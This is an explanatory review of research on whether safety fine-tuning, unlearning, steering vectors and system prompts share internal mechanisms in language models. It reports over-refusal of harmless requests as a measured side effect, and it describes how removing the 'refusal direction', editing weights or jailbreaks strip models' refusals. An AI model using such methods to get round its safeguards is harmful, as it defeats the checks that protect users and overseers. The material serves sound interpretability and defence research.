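# Do weight-level and prompt-level safety interventions act on different internal mechanisms?

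## What are the four kinds of safety intervention, and what would count as a shared mechanism?

A safety intervention changes a language model, or how someone runs it, to prevent harmful output. The four common kinds are safety fine-tuning, unlearning, steering and system prompts. Safety fine-tuning and unlearning change the model's weights, the numbers it acquired in training. Steering changes its activations, the numbers it computes while it runs, and a system prompt changes the text it receives. All four can prevent a harmful answer, whether or not they do so through the same internal mechanism. This matters because two safeguards that share a mechanism may fail under the same attack, and behaviour that one intervention suppresses may return through a mechanism that the intervention didn't change.

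A chemicals supplier might offer its customers an AI assistant. The assistant should explain how to store the products safely, but not how to make a toxic gas from them.

In safety fine-tuning, the developer trains the model further on such requests, either pairing each with a refusal or rewarding refusals over compliant answers. The model then declines, although the chemistry knowledge may remain in its weights.

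Unlearning tries to remove dangerous knowledge from the model. The developer picks a forget set, such as documents about producing toxic gases, and alters the weights until the model behaves as if it had never learned them. Lee, Kim and Jo (2026), in *Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching*, define the goal strictly, requiring that the resulting model be indistinguishable from one trained without the forget set. Such a model would have no need to refuse questions about producing toxic gases, because it would answer them badly.

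To steer the assistant towards refusal, an engineer records its activations on requests it refuses and requests it answers, averages each group, and subtracts the second average from the first. The difference is a steering vector. While the assistant runs, software adds a positive multiple of this vector to its activations, which makes it more likely to refuse.

With a system prompt, the supplier only has to write an instruction not to explain how to produce toxic gases, which is placed before the customer's first message.

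*From Weights to Activations* (Ostermann, Gurgurov and colleagues, 2026) describes a model's computation as a path across a landscape. Fine-tuning reshapes the landscape, prompting moves the starting point, and steering deflects the path along the way. The paper's literature review rates fine-tuning as reliable on its target task but resource-intensive, hard to reverse and liable to disturb other abilities. Prompting takes few resources and is trivial to reverse, but small changes in wording can alter its effect. Steering is also reversible. For safety, it also matters who can access the place where each intervention enters the model.

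| Intervention | Interface | How long it lasts | Who can apply it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safety fine-tuning | weights | across all conversations, until someone changes the weights again | the developer, or anyone holding the weights |
| Unlearning | weights | across all conversations, until someone changes the weights again | the developer, or anyone holding the weights |
| Steering vector | activations | while the software running the model adds the vector | whoever runs the model |
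| System prompt | input text | for the conversation that contains it | the operator, meaning the business that builds a product on the model, or anyone running the model |

A company that rents access to a model through a web service can usually write the system prompt and little else. Someone who has downloaded the weights can apply all four interventions, and can also delete the prompt, switch off the vector or train the refusals away.

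### How each intervention enters a transformer

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream, and every layer reads from it and adds to it. A layer has two main parts: an attention module, made up of several attention heads, and a small feed-forward network, or MLP. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, write the update at layer ℓ, leaving out some rescaling, as

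h_ℓ = h_{ℓ−1} + Attn_ℓ(h_{ℓ−1}) + MLP_ℓ(h′_ℓ)

where h′_ℓ is the stream after attention has made its addition. Because each step is a sum, the stream at any depth equals the original token vector plus everything that earlier components wrote. That is why it makes sense to ask how much a particular head contributed.

The MLP processes each token separately, and only attention moves information between tokens. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a head as reading from the residual streams of earlier tokens and writing the result into the stream of the current one, while a mask blocks it from reading later tokens. So the supplier's instruction, which sits at the start of the text, can influence the reply only if a head at some later token attends to it and carries information forward. The weights, the matrices inside the attention modules and MLPs, stay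 fixed from one prompt to the next.

Each intervention therefore acts on a particular part of the equation. A system prompt adds token vectors to the input and leaves the functions Attn and MLP unchanged. Steering replaces h_ℓ with h_ℓ + αv at a chosen layer, where v is the steering vector and α its strength. Fine-tuning and unlearning change the functions themselves. But the effects of all four must still pass through the remaining layers to reach the output, and they do so in the same residual stream. If a mechanism is the set of internal representations and components that carry an intervention's effect from its interface to the output, interventions with different interfaces could easily share one.

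### Three senses of "same mechanism"

The weakest claim of a shared mechanism, and the easiest to check, is that two interventions shift activations in similar directions. Researchers measure this with cosine similarity, which is 1 for two shifts in the same direction and 0 for two at right angles.

The claim can also be causal, meaning that neither intervention works unless the same heads, layers or directions are intact. Researchers can test this by disabling or replacing components and observing how the model's behaviour changes.

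"Shared mechanism" can also mean that both interventions break under the same pressure, such as a reworded request, a very long conversation, further training or tampering with activations. This is probably what a person defending a deployed system most wants to know, and they can often test it without looking at the model's internals. It is also the hardest sense to interpret, because two unrelated mechanisms can happen to share a weakness.

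A made-up toy model shows how the three can differ. The model refuses whenever the residual stream's component along some direction r exceeds 5 at the last token. Head A writes along r when a request looks dangerous, and head B writes along r when an earlier instruction forbids the topic. On the toxic-gas request, the unmodified model gets 2 from A and nothing from B, so it complies. Fine-tuning strengthens A until it writes 8. A system prompt leaves A at 2 and causes B to write 6. A steering vector adds 6 directly, after both heads have written.

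| | Value along r | Head A disabled | Head B disabled | Long chat cuts B to a third | Attacker subtracts 4 along r |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 8 | 0, complies | 8, refuses | 8, refuses | 4, complies |
| System prompt | 8 | 6, refuses | 2, complies | 4, complies | 4, complies |
| Steering | 8 | 6, refuses | 8, refuses | 8, refuses | 4, complies |

Measured at the last token, the three interventions are identical, since each moves the residual stream by 6 along r, with a cosine similarity of 1. Disabling the heads separates them, because fine-tuning depends on A, the prompt depends on B, and steering needs neither. Subtracting along r defeats all three, while a long chat that draws attention away from the instruction defeats only the prompt. The interventions therefore share the same mechanism after r but use different ones before it.

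Real models show similar divergences even within a single interface, so knowing the interface is not enough to identify the mechanism. In *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026) taught refusal to three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters using three methods: ordinary supervised fine-tuning, fine-tuning on written reasoning that justifies each safety decision, and preference optimisation, which trains on comparisons between better and worse answers. All three methods change the weights for the same purpose, but the choice of method altered how the models computed refusal, and training on reasoning produced a distinct kind of refusal computation in every model.

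### What probes can and cannot prove

A probe is a simple classifier that researchers train to read a property, such as whether a request is dangerous, from a model's activations. If a linear probe at a middle layer separates dangerous requests from harmless ones, that layer's activations contain this information in an accessible form.

Later layers may not use information that a probe can detect. In the miniature model, a probe on head A's output would detect danger under all three interventions, but it would also detect danger in the unmodified model, which still complies. Similarly, after unlearning, a probe may recover a "forgotten" fact from activations that the rest of the model no longer uses.

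Barez and colleagues recommend guarding against probes that score well for the wrong reasons. In a control task, the researcher assigns random labels to the inputs and trains a second probe on them. Selectivity is the real probe's accuracy minus the control probe's. If a flexible probe scores well on random labels, its accuracy mostly reflects its capacity to fit data. Low accuracy is also inconclusive, because the property may be present in a form the probe cannot capture.

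Amnesic probing adds a causal test. Given a probe direction w, the researcher removes the part of an activation h that lies along it,

h̃ = h − (h·w / ‖w‖²) w

and runs the rest of the model on what remains. If refusals drop, the removed information probably contributed to them, provided the removal took nothing else with it. If refusals hold steady, the question stays open, because the model may carry the same information along another direction or through another component.

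This may not matter much for detection, because a monitor that flags dangerous requests can work well even if it relies on information the model doesn't use. But a claim that two interventions share a mechanism requires evidence that the model does use that information.

### What activation patching can and cannot prove

Activation patching replaces activations in one run of a model with those from another, to test what effect they have on the output. *PatchLens* (2026) gives an example with three passes. In the first, the model completes "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Paris", and the researcher stores its activations. In the second, the model completes a parallel prompt about the Colosseum with "Rome". In the third, the researcher repeats the Colosseum prompt but replaces the activation at one layer and one token with the corresponding one from the first pass. If the output moves towards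 "Paris", that activation was enough to shift the answer in this context. If nothing changes, the information that distinguishes the two prompts lay elsewhere.

The method applies directly to safety interventions. Researchers can insert activations from a run with the supplier's instruction into a run without it, layer by layer, to see where the instruction's effect becomes enough to cause a refusal.

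*How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024) distinguishes exploratory from confirmatory patching. Exploratory patching tests components one at a time to find which are involved. Confirmatory patching starts from a hypothesis about a circuit, meaning a set of connected components, and replaces many activations at once to check whether the circuit covers the behaviour. Barez and colleagues judge a circuit by whether it is necessary, meaning that disabling it degrades the behaviour, and sufficient, meaning that it reproduces the behaviour when activations from a corrupted run replace everything outside it. They report that a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variation in a behaviour. Even a good account of how a prompt causes refusal is therefore likely to leave out a fair amount, and the overlap between two such accounts will miss anything that either one leaves out.

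Patching one component at a time also generally cannot show whether a component's effect would stay the same if another component changed, because it never tests states in which both have changed. For example, if patching a head raises a model's refusal score by 0.5, the head may not still contribute 0.5 after fine-tuning has changed the heads upstream of it. *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* (Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan, 2026) demonstrates this limit for hypotheses in the form of cubic polynomials. Where the connections between components are linear up to a constant, single-site patching cannot detect 30.0% of the dimensions of that class with two sites and 71.4% with five.

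The problem was less severe in trained models. In 185 runs on GPT-2 small, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3.5-9B, Kadu and colleagues never found exact blindness, though in 171 of them the predicted interaction was more than ten times as visible when they patched both sites together. When they directly tested one well-studied connection in GPT-2 small, changing the upstream head altered the downstream head's effect by only 2.62% of its typical size in the median run. One connection in a small, old model offers little reassurance, but it shows that single-site results can carry over and that researchers can check whether they do.

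Most work on steering and refusal concerns single directions, and patching a single direction raises a different worry. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) describes an "interpretability illusion" in which a patch along a direction changes the output through a pathway that is dormant in normal operation. The direction combines a part that tracks a property but has no effect on the output with a part that affects the output but does not normally vary with that property. Patching connects the two, creating a mechanism that can be mistaken for one the model already used. The same objection applies to steering, so Barez and colleagues treat successful steering as evidence of causal influence but not, by itself, as an explanation.

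Information already stored in the receiving model can also affect the result of patching. When a patched activation yields "Paris", the activation may have contained that answer, or it may have contained only the identity "Eiffel Tower", with the receiving model's later layers supplying the city. These two explanations lead to opposite conclusions about whether unlearning has erased the fact.

Kim, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *TULIP*, built a control for this. They fine-tuned one copy of Llama-3.1-8B on facts about fictitious authors, which could not have appeared in its ordinary training data. They trained a second copy, the oracle, on everything except the forget set. Alone, the oracle correctly predicted 61% of the tokens in the forget-set answers, since much of any answer is stock phrasing. Replacing its activation at the last token with the one from the fully trained copy raised accuracy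 to 100%. The oracle was not trained on these facts, so the inserted vector must have supplied them. Near the top of the network, such a vector is almost the answer itself, so success there means little. The earliest layer from which the transfer keeps working is more informative, and it varied widely between inputs.

Lee and colleagues run the comparison in the other direction. They insert activations from an unlearned model into the original model, which still holds the fact, and measure how far the probability of the right answer falls. Because any foreign activations might disturb the model somewhat, they first insert activations from a model that never trained on the forget set and use that drop as a baseline. If the unlearned model's activations at a layer cause an equally large drop, it has lost the knowledge at that layer as thoroughly as if it had never learned it. If they cause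 no drop, the original model can still recover the fact from them. Both designs depend on a retrained reference model, which is easy to produce for invented authors but very expensive for real hazardous knowledge spread through a pre-training corpus.

### The confound of earlier safety training

Researchers nearly always apply prompts and steering vectors to models that have already had safety training, and better tools do not remove this problem. For example, *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (Arditi, Obeso and colleagues, 2024) identified the refusal direction, whose removal reduces refusal and whose addition induces it, in 13 open chat models of up to 72 billion parameters. If a system prompt turns out to push activations along that direction, one explanation is that prompts and safety training independently arrive at the same mechanism. Another is that training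 built the mechanism and the prompt only activates it. In the miniature model, the second explanation would mean that fine-tuning created the threshold on r.

The natural control is a base model, which has been pre-trained on text but not yet trained to be an assistant. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) extracted refusal directions from the base and Instruct versions of Llama-3.1-8B and found very low cosine similarity between them. The Instruct model refused 98% of harmful requests. Removing its own refusal direction cut that to 1%, while removing the base model's direction cut it only to 95%. Adding the Instruct direction made the model refuse every harmless request, while adding the base direction made it refuse 8% of them. For truthfulness, however, the base model's directions steered the Instruct model about as well as the Instruct model's own. The confound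 is therefore far more serious for refusal than for some other properties.

*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) points out two possible explanations when a model no longer responds to an old steering vector, as happened here. The model may have stopped being steerable along any single direction, or it may now rely on a rotated version of the old one. The Instruct model responds strongly to its own vector, so it is still steerable, but along a different direction.

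Safety training may not build refusal from nothing. In *Base LLMs Refuse Too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) gave 100 harmful requests to each of three base models, which refused 48% of them on average, compared with 90% for the chat versions. In Qwen 1.5 0.5B and Gemma 2 9B, refusal directions from the chat models could also induce and suppress refusals in the base models. This is compatible with the results of Du and colleagues, who tested the opposite transfer, from base to chat. Perhaps the base models already contain components that turn the chat model's signal into a refusal but hardly produce that signal themselves, while the chat models have come to depend on it.

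Base models are also an imperfect control, because the pre-training data of Qwen 1.5 and Gemma 2 postdate ChatGPT and may contain its refusals. Kissane and colleagues therefore included LLaMA 1 7B, whose data are older. It refused about half of the harmful requests too, but removing a refusal direction did not stop these refusals, and they were short and blunt, unlike the long, moralising refusals of its chat version, so safety training seems to have added something new in this model.

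The most direct test of prompts is in the discussion under the same post. Pythia 12B, a base model with openly documented training data, refused 13% of harmful requests. It refused all of them when they were preceded by the system prompt of the chat model Vicuna, which describes a helpful, detailed and polite assistant and contains no instruction to refuse anything. Many of the refusals were classed as "incompetent", meaning that the model claimed not to understand the request or to be unable to help. In this one informal test, then, a prompt raised the refusal rate of a model that had no safety training. But a model that refuses by claiming incompetence may not be using the mechanism that safety training builds.

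## What does safety fine-tuning change inside a model?

Safety fine-tuning has to make a model refuse far more harmful requests than its base version does, while still answering harmless ones. In the simplest version, a developer pairs each request x with an approved response y⁺, which is a refusal if x is harmful and an ordinary answer if it isn't, and trains the model to minimise

ℓ(y⁺) = −log p(y⁺ | x)

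where p(y⁺ | x) is the probability that the model assigns to the approved response. At each step, the training software works out how a small change to each weight would affect ℓ, then adjusts the weights to reduce it. By the end, each weight matrix W has become W + ΔW.

This loss depends only on the model's output, so many different internal changes could reduce it. Training might teach the model to recognise harm, to refuse requests it already recognises as harmful, or to refuse whenever certain words appear.

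### The refusal direction

In 2024, Arditi and colleagues proposed that refusal depends on one direction in the residual stream. They computed candidates for this direction in the same way as the steering vector in the chemicals example, subtracting the average activation on 128 harmless instructions from the average on 128 harmful ones. Chat models wrap each instruction in a fixed template, and the template tokens after the instruction are the last ones the model processes before it replies. The researchers computed one candidate for each of these token positions at every layer. They tested the candidates on 32 more instructions of each type and kept the one that best suppressed refusal when removed and induced it when added, while otherwise changing the model little. They applied both interventions to every token, removing the direction at every layer but adding it only at the layer it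 came from.

Removing the direction did little damage to general ability. In Llama-3 70B, accuracy on the knowledge test MMLU moved from 79.9% to 79.8%. Scores on TruthfulQA fell consistently, perhaps because its questions, which cover misinformation and conspiracy theories among other topics, are close to what models refuse to discuss. The method worked on models that had learned to refuse through either ordinary fine-tuning or preference optimisation. All safety training might therefore end in the same mechanism, although the toy model illustrated that models can share a direction near the output while the computations before it differ.

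It is also unclear what the direction represents. With the direction added, Gemma 7B refused to list the benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. The direction may therefore represent a judgement that the request is harmful, which then leads to refusal. Arditi and colleagues acknowledge that it could stand for "harm" or "danger".

One of their results suggests that the direction isn't the only route to refusal, at least in Llama-2. After they edited the weights so that the model could no longer write along this direction, Llama-2 7B gave harmful answers to 79.9% of test requests without its default system prompt, but to only 22.6% with it. The 13B and 70B versions showed the same pattern. In Qwen 7B, the prompt made almost no difference. Llama-2's prompt contains explicit safety guidelines and Qwen's is minimal, but further tests indicated that the wording alone did not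 explain the difference between the models.

### How a small weight change separates safe from unsafe requests

The refusal direction describes a model's activations, not how training changed its weights. *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?* (Jain, Lubana and colleagues, 2024) studied those changes in a small transformer trained on artificial data, which allowed exact control over what made a request unsafe.

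Each artificial request combined a task with the material to perform it on. Whether a request was unsafe depended on the combination, just as "design a bomb" is unsafe but "design a bicycle" and "give the history of bombs" are not, so the model could not succeed by reacting to the task or the material alone. The researchers first trained the model to carry out all the tasks, then trained it to keep doing so for safe combinations and to output a special "null" token, representing a refusal, for unsafe ones.

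They compared three training objectives. Supervised tuning minimised ℓ(y⁺), as above. The other two also used a dispreferred response y⁻, such as carrying out an unsafe task. Their version of unlearning minimised

ℓ(y⁺) − γ ℓ(y⁻)

which makes the approved response more likely and the dispreferred one less likely, with γ setting the balance. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) pursues the same two aims, but measures progress relative to the model as it was before safety training.

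Supervised fine-tuning, DPO and unlearning all separated activations for safe and unsafe requests into distinct clusters in the model's later layers. The clusters were further apart after DPO and unlearning than after supervised fine-tuning. After tuning, a single direction accounted for nearly 62% of the variance in activations among unsafe requests, compared with 12% among safe ones. With activations arranged this way, taking the difference between the average activations for safe and unsafe requests would find a strong refusal direction.

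The researchers traced the clusters to the change ΔW in the MLPs' weights. Simplified to a single component, such a change acts on an activation a as

ΔW a = σ (v·a) u

where v is the direction it reads, u the direction it writes, and σ its strength. Suppose that σ is 10, and that v·a is 0.9 for "design a bomb" and 0.02 for "design a bicycle". The change then adds 9 units along u to the first request and 0.2 to the second. Jain and colleagues found this selectivity in the trained models, where ΔW had a clear effect on unsafe inputs and almost none on safe ones. They also found that it wrote mostly in directions that the original matrix could not produce, so its output did not get lost among the model's existing signals.

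To test causation, they scaled ΔW by a factor α, giving weights W + αΔW. Raising α from 0 to 1 mainly changed the model's behaviour on unsafe inputs. Values above 1 made the supervised model more resistant to jailbreaks (inputs designed to get around safety training) without harming its performance on safe inputs. Successful jailbreaks had activations close to those of safe requests, so ΔW had little effect on them. Simulated attacks on one of the DPO models succeeded between 31.5% and 97.2% of the time, depending on the type of attack.

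The clustering also appeared between Llama-2 7B and Llama-3 8B and their chat versions, but the comparison of the three training methods comes from the artificial setting. The "unlearning" method tested there is also closer to refusal training than to removing knowledge, because it teaches the model an approved response to unsafe requests. The similarity between the three methods therefore doesn't show that unlearning a body of hazardous knowledge would work the same way.

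### Which weights carry refusal?

In *Localizing Safety Alignment*, Zong, Mohanty and Krishnamachari (2026) looked for the relevant weights in full-sized models. They used two pairs of models with 7 to 8 billion parameters, each pairing a safety-trained model with a counterpart that had the same architecture but no safety training. They copied selected weights from the safety-trained model into its counterpart. They tested on prompts that the safety-trained model refused and the counterpart answered, so the refusal rate would be 0% with no weights copied and 100% with all of them copied.

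In their largest test, which used one of the model pairs and 100 harmful prompts, copying all the MLP weights produced 61 refusals and copying all the attention weights produced 8. Copying the MLP weights also produced more refusals in the second pair, which was tested on smaller sets. These results agree with Jain and colleagues' findings. But MLPs hold roughly four times as many weights as attention modules in a model like Llama-3.1-8B, so copying them is also a bigger intervention. Copying one or the other produced refusals on at most 69 of the 100 prompts, so at least 31 refusals needed some combination of MLP, attention and other weights.

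The evidence for a particular depth is weaker. Zong and colleagues divided the MLPs into blocks of four layers and added them one at a time, each time choosing the block that added the most refusals. Layers 8–11 came first in all six searches. But on the 100 prompts, this block produced only 13 refusals by itself, barely more than the 11 from layers 20–23. In the second pair, it produced two, zero and one refusals on three sets of 30 prompts, so its ranking there is based on very few cases. The middle layers may matter somewhat more than others, but most of the trained behaviour depends on changes spread through the network.

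A block's contribution also depends on which other changes are present. In the 100-prompt test, refusals rose to 64 with six of the seven blocks in place and fell to 61 when the researchers added the last. Researchers therefore cannot locate refusal simply by adding up the effects of separate parts. The model with the full MLP transplant also refused 33 of 100 harmless prompts, which suggests that useful and excessive refusal rely on many of the same weights.

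Influential weights can be in the middle of a network even if refusal is determined in later layers. When Nguyen and colleagues patched activations in the models they had trained, the largest effects on refusal came from late layers. Both results can hold if trained weights in the middle layers write a signal that later layers turn into a response.

### One direction or several?

Models refuse for many reasons besides harm, such as lacking information, being unable to produce an image, or not having the feelings a user asks about. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) computed separate directions for eleven categories of refusal in Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B. The directions for hate speech and for help with crimes were very similar (cosine similarity 0.92), while those for incomplete requests and for mistaken refusals of harmless requests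 were almost at right angles (−0.06).

But adding almost any of these vectors at high strength made the models refuse nearly everything, including harmless requests. The style of refusal differed by vector. A vector from incomplete requests made the model say briefly that it was confused, while one from requests for professional advice produced moral judgements and disclaimers.

To explain this, Joad and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a network that breaks each activation down into a few features from a large learned dictionary. For each of eleven categories, they listed the 1,000 of 16,384 features that best separated refused requests from answered ones. At layer 20 of Gemma, 517 features appeared on every list. A vector for any category therefore activates many of these shared features, and the remaining features account for differences in style and subject.

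Removing directions had less consistent effects. The unmodified models refused 50 of the 100 harmful test prompts. In Gemma, removing the direction for criminal requests eliminated these refusals, but removing the direction for incomplete requests left a refusal rate of 34%. In Llama, the rate stayed between 35% and 64% whichever direction the researchers removed. Joad and colleagues infer that Llama has redundant routes to refusal, but Du and colleagues had almost abolished refusal in the Instruct version of the same model by removing one direction. Joad and colleagues may have removed a less important direction, because they took their vectors from a fixed position in a middle layer instead of searching for the most effective one, as Arditi and colleagues did.

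There is other evidence against a unique refusal direction. According to the summary in *Minionese* (2026), Wollschläger and colleagues (2025) found families of directions, arranged in cones, that can each control refusal. Arditi and colleagues' experiments show that their direction has a strong causal effect, but other directions could have one too.

Refusals based on ignorance are a useful comparison because they are worded similarly to safety refusals but have nothing to do with harm. In *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched prompts. Each set contained a question about something fictional or unknowable, a sensitive or harmful request, and an answerable version of each. Subtracting each answerable version from its counterpart gave one direction for "I don't know" refusals and another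 for safety refusals.

The two directions had a cosine similarity of 0.70 to 0.79 across six models, measured at the layer where they were most similar. Joad and colleagues had found a similarity of only 0.30 between the directions for general safety refusals and for refusals of unsupported requests, but those two categories also differed in topic and form. Son and colleagues kept topic and form nearly constant.

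The overlap between the two types of refusal was asymmetric. A probe trained to detect safety refusals identified "I don't know" refusals with 80–86% accuracy, but a probe trained on "I don't know" refusals identified safety refusals with only 58–63% accuracy, not far above the 50% expected by chance. The two types differed most clearly in the last few layers, where one became associated with words about availability and uncertainty, and the other with words about law and privacy.

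Son and colleagues conclude that the decision to refuse forms first and the reason for it forms later. The late appearance of the reasons supports this, but the imbalance between the probes was present from the early layers, so the two types are never fully interchangeable. The researchers also kept only prompts that all six models refused or answered as intended, which makes the sample selective. Safety training that strengthens the shared component could also make a model less willing to answer questions at the edge of its knowledge.

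### How the training method shapes the mechanism

Most of these studies examined finished chat models, whose training histories differ in many ways. Nguyen and colleagues instead applied their three methods to base versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen3-8B. They used the same 16,000 ordinary prompts and 4,000 safety prompts for supervised and reasoning-augmented tuning. ORPO, their form of preference optimisation, requires pairs of chosen and rejected responses, and they trained it on a different set of 11,179 prompts. The comparison between supervised and reasoning-augmented tuning is therefore better controlled than comparisons with ORPO.

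The table gives the rate of harmful responses on StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests presented both directly and in disguise. It also gives the rate of refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless requests that resemble harmful ones. The last column lists the components that affected refusal most when Nguyen and colleagues patched them.

| Model | Training method | Harmful responses | Harmless requests refused | Most influential components |
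|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | supervised | 34.3% | 59.6% | one attention head, which suppresses refusal |
| Llama | reasoning-augmented | 6.7% | 42.8% | one late MLP, which promotes refusal |
| Llama | ORPO | 1.2% | 34.4% | several MLPs |
| Gemma | supervised | 31.0% | 36.0% | many components with similar effects |
| Gemma | reasoning-augmented | 7.9% | 0.8% | late MLPs with opposing effects |
| Gemma | ORPO | 0.0% | 31.6% | many components with similar effects |
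| Qwen | supervised | 7.4% | 62.4% | late MLPs, which promote refusal |
| Qwen | reasoning-augmented | 4.3% | 24.0% | one late MLP, which suppresses refusal |
| Qwen | ORPO | 3.8% | 32.0% | late MLPs, which promote refusal |

In all three models, the refusal directions from supervised tuning and ORPO were more similar to each other than to the one from reasoning-augmented tuning. In Qwen, the directions from supervised tuning and ORPO were strongest in the middle layers and then weakened, while the direction from reasoning-augmented tuning grew gradually stronger through the network.

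Timing may explain part of this contrast. The reasoning-augmented Gemma and Qwen models write out their reasoning before they answer, even when the request is harmless. Their response may not yet be determined at the end of the prompt, where researchers usually measure the refusal direction. A weaker or differently oriented signal there could mean that the response is determined later, in the text the model writes, or that it is determined by a different internal mechanism. For someone defending the model, a difference in timing is still a real difference in mechanism, because an attacker can also target the written reasoning.

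The effects of supervised tuning also depended on the base model. The component with the largest effect in Llama was an attention head, while the effect in Gemma was spread across many components and the effect in Qwen came mainly from MLPs. Nguyen and colleagues link these patterns to different weaknesses. The supervised Llama and Gemma models were especially vulnerable to attacks that reframe a request, for instance as role play, while Qwen remained vulnerable to encoded text. With only three architectures, the evidence for this link is suggestive at best. The component rankings were also unstable in some cases. When the researchers resampled the prompts for the Gemma models, the rankings correlated at 0.93 under reasoning-augmented tuning, but at only 0.45 under supervised tuning and 0.39 under ORPO.

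Even with these reservations, "weight-level" covers more than one mechanism. A study that compares fine-tuning with prompting therefore compares one training method, applied to one base model, with a prompt, and its result may not hold for other methods or models.

### Recognising harm and deciding to refuse

A model may answer a dangerous request because it doesn't represent the request as harmful, or because it does but still fails to refuse. *Minionese* reports that Zhao and colleagues (2025) found separate directions for harmfulness, at the end of the user's instruction, and for refusal, at the template tokens that follow. Some jailbreaks suppressed refusal while the model continued to represent the request as harmful. This differs from Jain and colleagues' account, in which a successful jailbreak makes the trained weights process an unsafe request as if it were safe. Both accounts may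 be right about different attacks, or about different points in the computation.

*Knowing without Acting* (2026) describes a direct test of whether recognising harm is separate from refusing. The researchers disabled the attention heads they had identified as necessary for refusal, then added a vector representing harm at up to 20 times its base strength. Refusals did not increase. Recognising harm is therefore not enough to cause refusal without these heads, though it may still be the usual trigger in an intact model.

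*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) examines which of the two steps training changes, using published checkpoints from throughout the training of OLMo-3-7B. Three directions that distinguish moral from neutral text nearly reached their final pre-training form early in that stage, with a cosine similarity of 0.87 after 1,000 training steps and 0.999 by the end. Supervised fine-tuning then rotated these directions by about 40 degrees, and later training left them in place. By contrast, the refusal direction had a cosine similarity of only 0.155 to its nearest equivalent in the base model, though a matched random baseline rarely exceeded about half that value. Removing the refusal direction cut refusals from 25% to zero and barely affected the model's moral judgements.

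Reblitz-Richardson also swapped parts of the activations between 42 pairs of matched requests to see what information refusal depends on. As the swapped portion grew, moral judgement drew on more of the moral directions, but refusal responded to little beyond a single direction for harm. About three-quarters of the causal input to refusal lay outside the moral directions. These results are consistent with pre-training supplying a broad understanding of right and wrong, and safety training adding a narrow connection from harm to refusal.

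Factual knowledge also seems to survive post-training. Du and colleagues used patching to locate where Llama-3.1-8B stores simple facts, and the resulting maps for the base and Instruct versions correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. The facts were about cities, numbers and translations rather than hazardous chemistry, but the result gives no evidence that ordinary post-training removes what a model knows.

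Current evidence suggests that safety fine-tuning mainly changes how a model's recognition of harm leads to refusal, and does much less to create that recognition. Jain and colleagues' artificial model is a partial exception. Nothing in its earlier training marked any combination as unsafe, so safety training had to teach it which ones were. A real model might likewise need to learn about kinds of harm that its pre-training data rarely cover.

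The connection also varies between model families. In less extensive tests, Reblitz-Richardson found that refusal in Llama-3.1-8B draws on broad moral content, while the result for Qwen2.5-7B was inconclusive. GPT-OSS-20B writes out its reasoning before it answers. Its refusals depend on harm, but the written reasoning can also lead it to refuse or to comply.

A direction that appears to measure whether a model recognizes harm can mostly track the punctuation mark or word that ends the request. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) computed a harm direction at the last token of the instruction, the position that Zhao and colleagues had used. In 71 of 75 training runs, the readings depended largely on which token that was. Evidence that a model recognized a request as harmful should therefore include a control for how the request ends.

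## What does a safety instruction in the system prompt change?

A system prompt does not change the weights, so any refusals it causes must come from components the model already has. Safety fine-tuning seems mainly to strengthen the link between recognising harm and refusing. A safety instruction might use the same link, or it might help the model recognise harmful requests.

In *On Prompt-Driven Safeguarding for Large Language Models*, Zheng, Yin and colleagues (2024) tested both explanations on eight chat models of about 7 billion parameters. They generated 100 harmful and 100 harmless questions in pairs that shared a verb, such as how to dispose of evidence after a crime and how to dispose of recyclable materials. The harmful and harmless questions were also similar in length, which made them harder to tell apart by form alone. Each model answered every question 20 times without a system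 prompt and 20 times with each of three safety prompts: Llama-2's official one, a shortened version of it, and Mistral's official one.

Zheng and colleagues recorded the last input token's activation at the top layer and plotted it along the two directions in which these activations varied most. Without a safety prompt, harmful and harmless questions already formed largely separate groups. Adding safety prompts moved both groups in similar directions without noticeably separating them further. To relate this movement to behaviour, the researchers fitted a classifier to each model's refusal rates and used it to find a direction along which refusal became more likely. The safety prompts usually moved questions along that direction, most clearly the harmful ones.

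The table gives the percentages of harmful questions answered and harmless questions refused, without a system prompt and with Llama-2's official one.

| Model | Harmful answered, no prompt | Harmful answered, safety prompt | Harmless refused, no prompt | Harmless refused, safety prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2 Chat | 0 | 0 | 4 | 21 |
| Code Llama Instruct | 4 | 1 | 6 | 20 |
| Vicuna 1.5 | 21 | 5 | 1 | 8 |
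| Orca 2 | 54 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.1 | 65 | 20 | 0 | 5 |
| Mistral Instruct 0.2 | 27 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 67 | 12 | 0 | 2 |
| OpenChat 3.5 (1210) | 58 | 3 | 0 | 1 |

False refusals rose in all eight models. Llama-2 Chat and Code Llama already gave few harmful answers because of their extensive safety training, so the prompt mostly made them refuse more harmless questions. The prompt's wording also mattered. With the shortened prompt, Mistral Instruct 0.1 still answered 55% of the harmful questions.

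Zheng and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly by replacing the words of the safety prompt with trainable vectors. They optimised these to move harmful questions towards refusal and harmless ones away from it, while keeping the two groups distinguishable. On two sets of 100 harmful requests, the models complied with an average of 9.8% and 10.3% under the ordinary prompt, and 1.6% and 1.4% under the optimised one. When the researchers trained only for recognition, compliance was 7.8% and 10.0%. When they trained only for refusal, it was 1.8% and 0.5%.

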